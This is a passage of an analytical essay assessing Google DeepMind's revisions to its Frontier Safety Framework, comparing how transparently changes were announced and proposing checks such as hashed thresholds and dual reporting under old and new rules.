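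*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the company's own account. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed each commitment from one version to the next and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, strength or trigger. Zhu then checked whether the company's announcement or change log identified the change and its direction.

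| | Version 2.0 to 3.0 | Version 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 17 | 6 |
| Strengthened | 7 | 10 |
| Added | 8 | 11 |
| All material changes | 32 | 27 |
| Clearly announced | 8 | 14 |
| Partly announced | 11 | 10 |
| Not identified | 13 | 3 |

The share of changes that Google DeepMind did not clearly announce fell from 75 percent in its September 2025 revision to 48 percent in its April 2026 revision. The April share was the lowest among the eight revisions, by various companies, for which Zhu could calculate it. But across its two revisions, Google DeepMind clearly announced 11 of the 17 commitments it strengthened and none of the 23 it weakened. A reader who relied on the company's summaries would therefore have thought the revisions were stricter than they were.

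The exact counts are uncertain. Zhu classed a change as weakening even if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another, which inflates that group. Claude, a model made by Google DeepMind's rival Anthropic, helped with the first round of classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. Classifications by other Claude models largely matched Zhu's on whether commitments had become weaker, but matched less often on whether Google DeepMind had announced a change. Zhu also stresses that an unannounced change is not evidence that the company meant to hide it.

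### Six tests

The arguments on both sides suggest six things to check. A company could fit a rule to a result, so readers need to know which came first and what the result would have been under the old rule. Vague wording could let the company approve almost any model, so readers also need thresholds they can apply themselves. If revisions come from learning, the reasons for them should apply to other models and hold up under outside criticism, and the revisions should sometimes make release harder.

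| Test | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish the change before it judged the next model? | Probably, but test dates are unknown | Yes, for the next full assessment |
| Did it also report that model under the old rule? | No | Partly, because most definitions stayed the same |
| Are the thresholds numerical and public? | No, and it dropped two published figures | No |
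| Does the stated reason hold apart from the model in question? | Yes for expected harm, but some changes had no stated reason | Yes for tracked levels, no for moving an alert threshold |
| Did anyone outside review the change? | Outside experts contributed, but no review is public | No review before publication is public |
| Did some changes make release harder? | Yes, though more commitments became weaker | Yes, and fewer became weaker |

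Google DeepMind did well on timing. It published version 3.0 before the Gemini 3 Pro model card. Version 3.1 came out 118 days before the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the next model with a full assessment. Early scores could still have influenced the wording. To rule that out, the company would have to publish the dates on which it settled the wording and ran the first relevant test.

Version 3.0 does worst on whether results were also reported under the old definitions, because the company reported Gemini 3 Pro only under the redefined cyber and CBRN levels. This was hardly a problem with the April revision, which left most definitions unchanged.

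Neither version publishes enough numbers, and version 3.0 dropped the figures for cyberattack costs and AI progress. The company might reasonably fear that publishing detailed CBRN alert thresholds would help attackers or encourage developers to train for the test. It could still prove that it hadn't moved the thresholds by publishing a cryptographic hash of them before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. The company could later show the document to a regulator, who would recompute the hash and check that it matches. The company would need to add random text to the document before computing the hash, because otherwise outsiders could work out a simple threshold by trying every likely number.

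One way to judge a stated reason for a revision is to ask whether it would still hold if the model had scored differently. The argument for measuring expected harm would have been just as good if Deep Think had failed every CBRN test. Google DeepMind's wish to catch less extreme risks sooner is also a reason for the tracked levels, regardless of any model's score.

Other changes do worse on this test. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its critical levels, which hardly explains why it deleted the figure for faster AI progress. It gave no reason for dropping the rule that governance bodies must approve a response plan after an alert. If the company uses its option to move an alert threshold in response to an alert, that change can't pass the test, because the decision depends on the model that has just crossed the threshold. It is therefore especially important for the company to publish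 each use of this option.

When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that choosing the right thresholds would "require the input of broader society, including governments". Under version 3.1, however, internal corporate bodies review each update. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI member, notes that the company may involve outsiders "as needed" but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information.

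Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro, but not the revised rule. Google DeepMind itself reviewed their findings and concluded that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". According to Zhu, companies that sign the EU's Code must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office could therefore review a change soon after the company makes it, but receiving an update does not mean the office has approved it.

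Both revisions made some releases harder, version 3.0 through wider reviews of safety cases and version 3.1 through tracked levels and stricter security. Version 3.1 does well on Zhu's counts, but these give a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban on release. The timing of a stricter rule also matters, because a company could tighten the rules for dangerous models it doesn't yet have while loosening those for the models it is about to release. Most of the stricter rules apply at levels that no model up to Gemini 3.7 Flash is on record as reaching, so they have placed little burden on the company so far.

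### Reporting a model under both rules

The missing result under the old rule would be the easiest gap to fill. After a revision, Google DeepMind could report results for the next fully assessed model under both the old and new definitions, with only the new one determining what the company had to do. Similarly, companies that change an accounting method usually recalculate the previous year's figures so that investors can compare the two years.

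For CBRN, the company reported only that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under version 3.0. A second line would have given its status under version 2.0, with three possible results:

| Alert threshold under version 2.0 | What readers would have learned |
|---|---|
| Not reached | The revision made no difference to this model's alert status |
| Reached | The revision removed an alert, so the company should explain why the old alert would have been misleading |
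| Uncertain | The new rule gave a clear answer where the old one did not |

With the second result, readers would know which alert had disappeared and could judge the company's explanation. The result would not prove the revision wrong, because a better threshold should remove some alerts if the old one was too sensitive.

Google DeepMind already had much of the evidence it needed to apply the old rule, because its open-ended questions covered attackers with different resources, equipment and aims. Its experts would still have had to judge the same answers against the old definition. If a panel of 15 experts, the size of Deep Think's, spent two days each on this, it would take 30 working days. That is a guess, but it suggests that the extra work would be modest compared with a full assessment.

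Reporting both results would take more work if the company had to keep running tests it considered obsolete. It could limit that work by reporting results under both the old and new rules only for the first fully assessed model after a revision, and only where a definition had changed. It might also have to delay a release by a few days, or publish the result under the old rule shortly after the release.

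Publicity is probably a greater deterrent. A headline about an alert under a discarded rule could alarm people needlessly, and companies that expected such headlines might delay useful revisions or keep poor definitions. The company could reduce this risk by explaining in advance what the old result would and would not mean, though some reporters would ignore the explanation.

Reporting both results also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. The old CBRN definition depends on words such as "significantly" and "substantially", so staff who preferred the new rule could interpret the old one to give the same answer. The method would work better for the old cyber level because it specifies a tenfold reduction in costs. For CBRN, the company could ask the experts to judge the model against both definitions before telling them which one will count, then publish how many thought it had reached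 each threshold.
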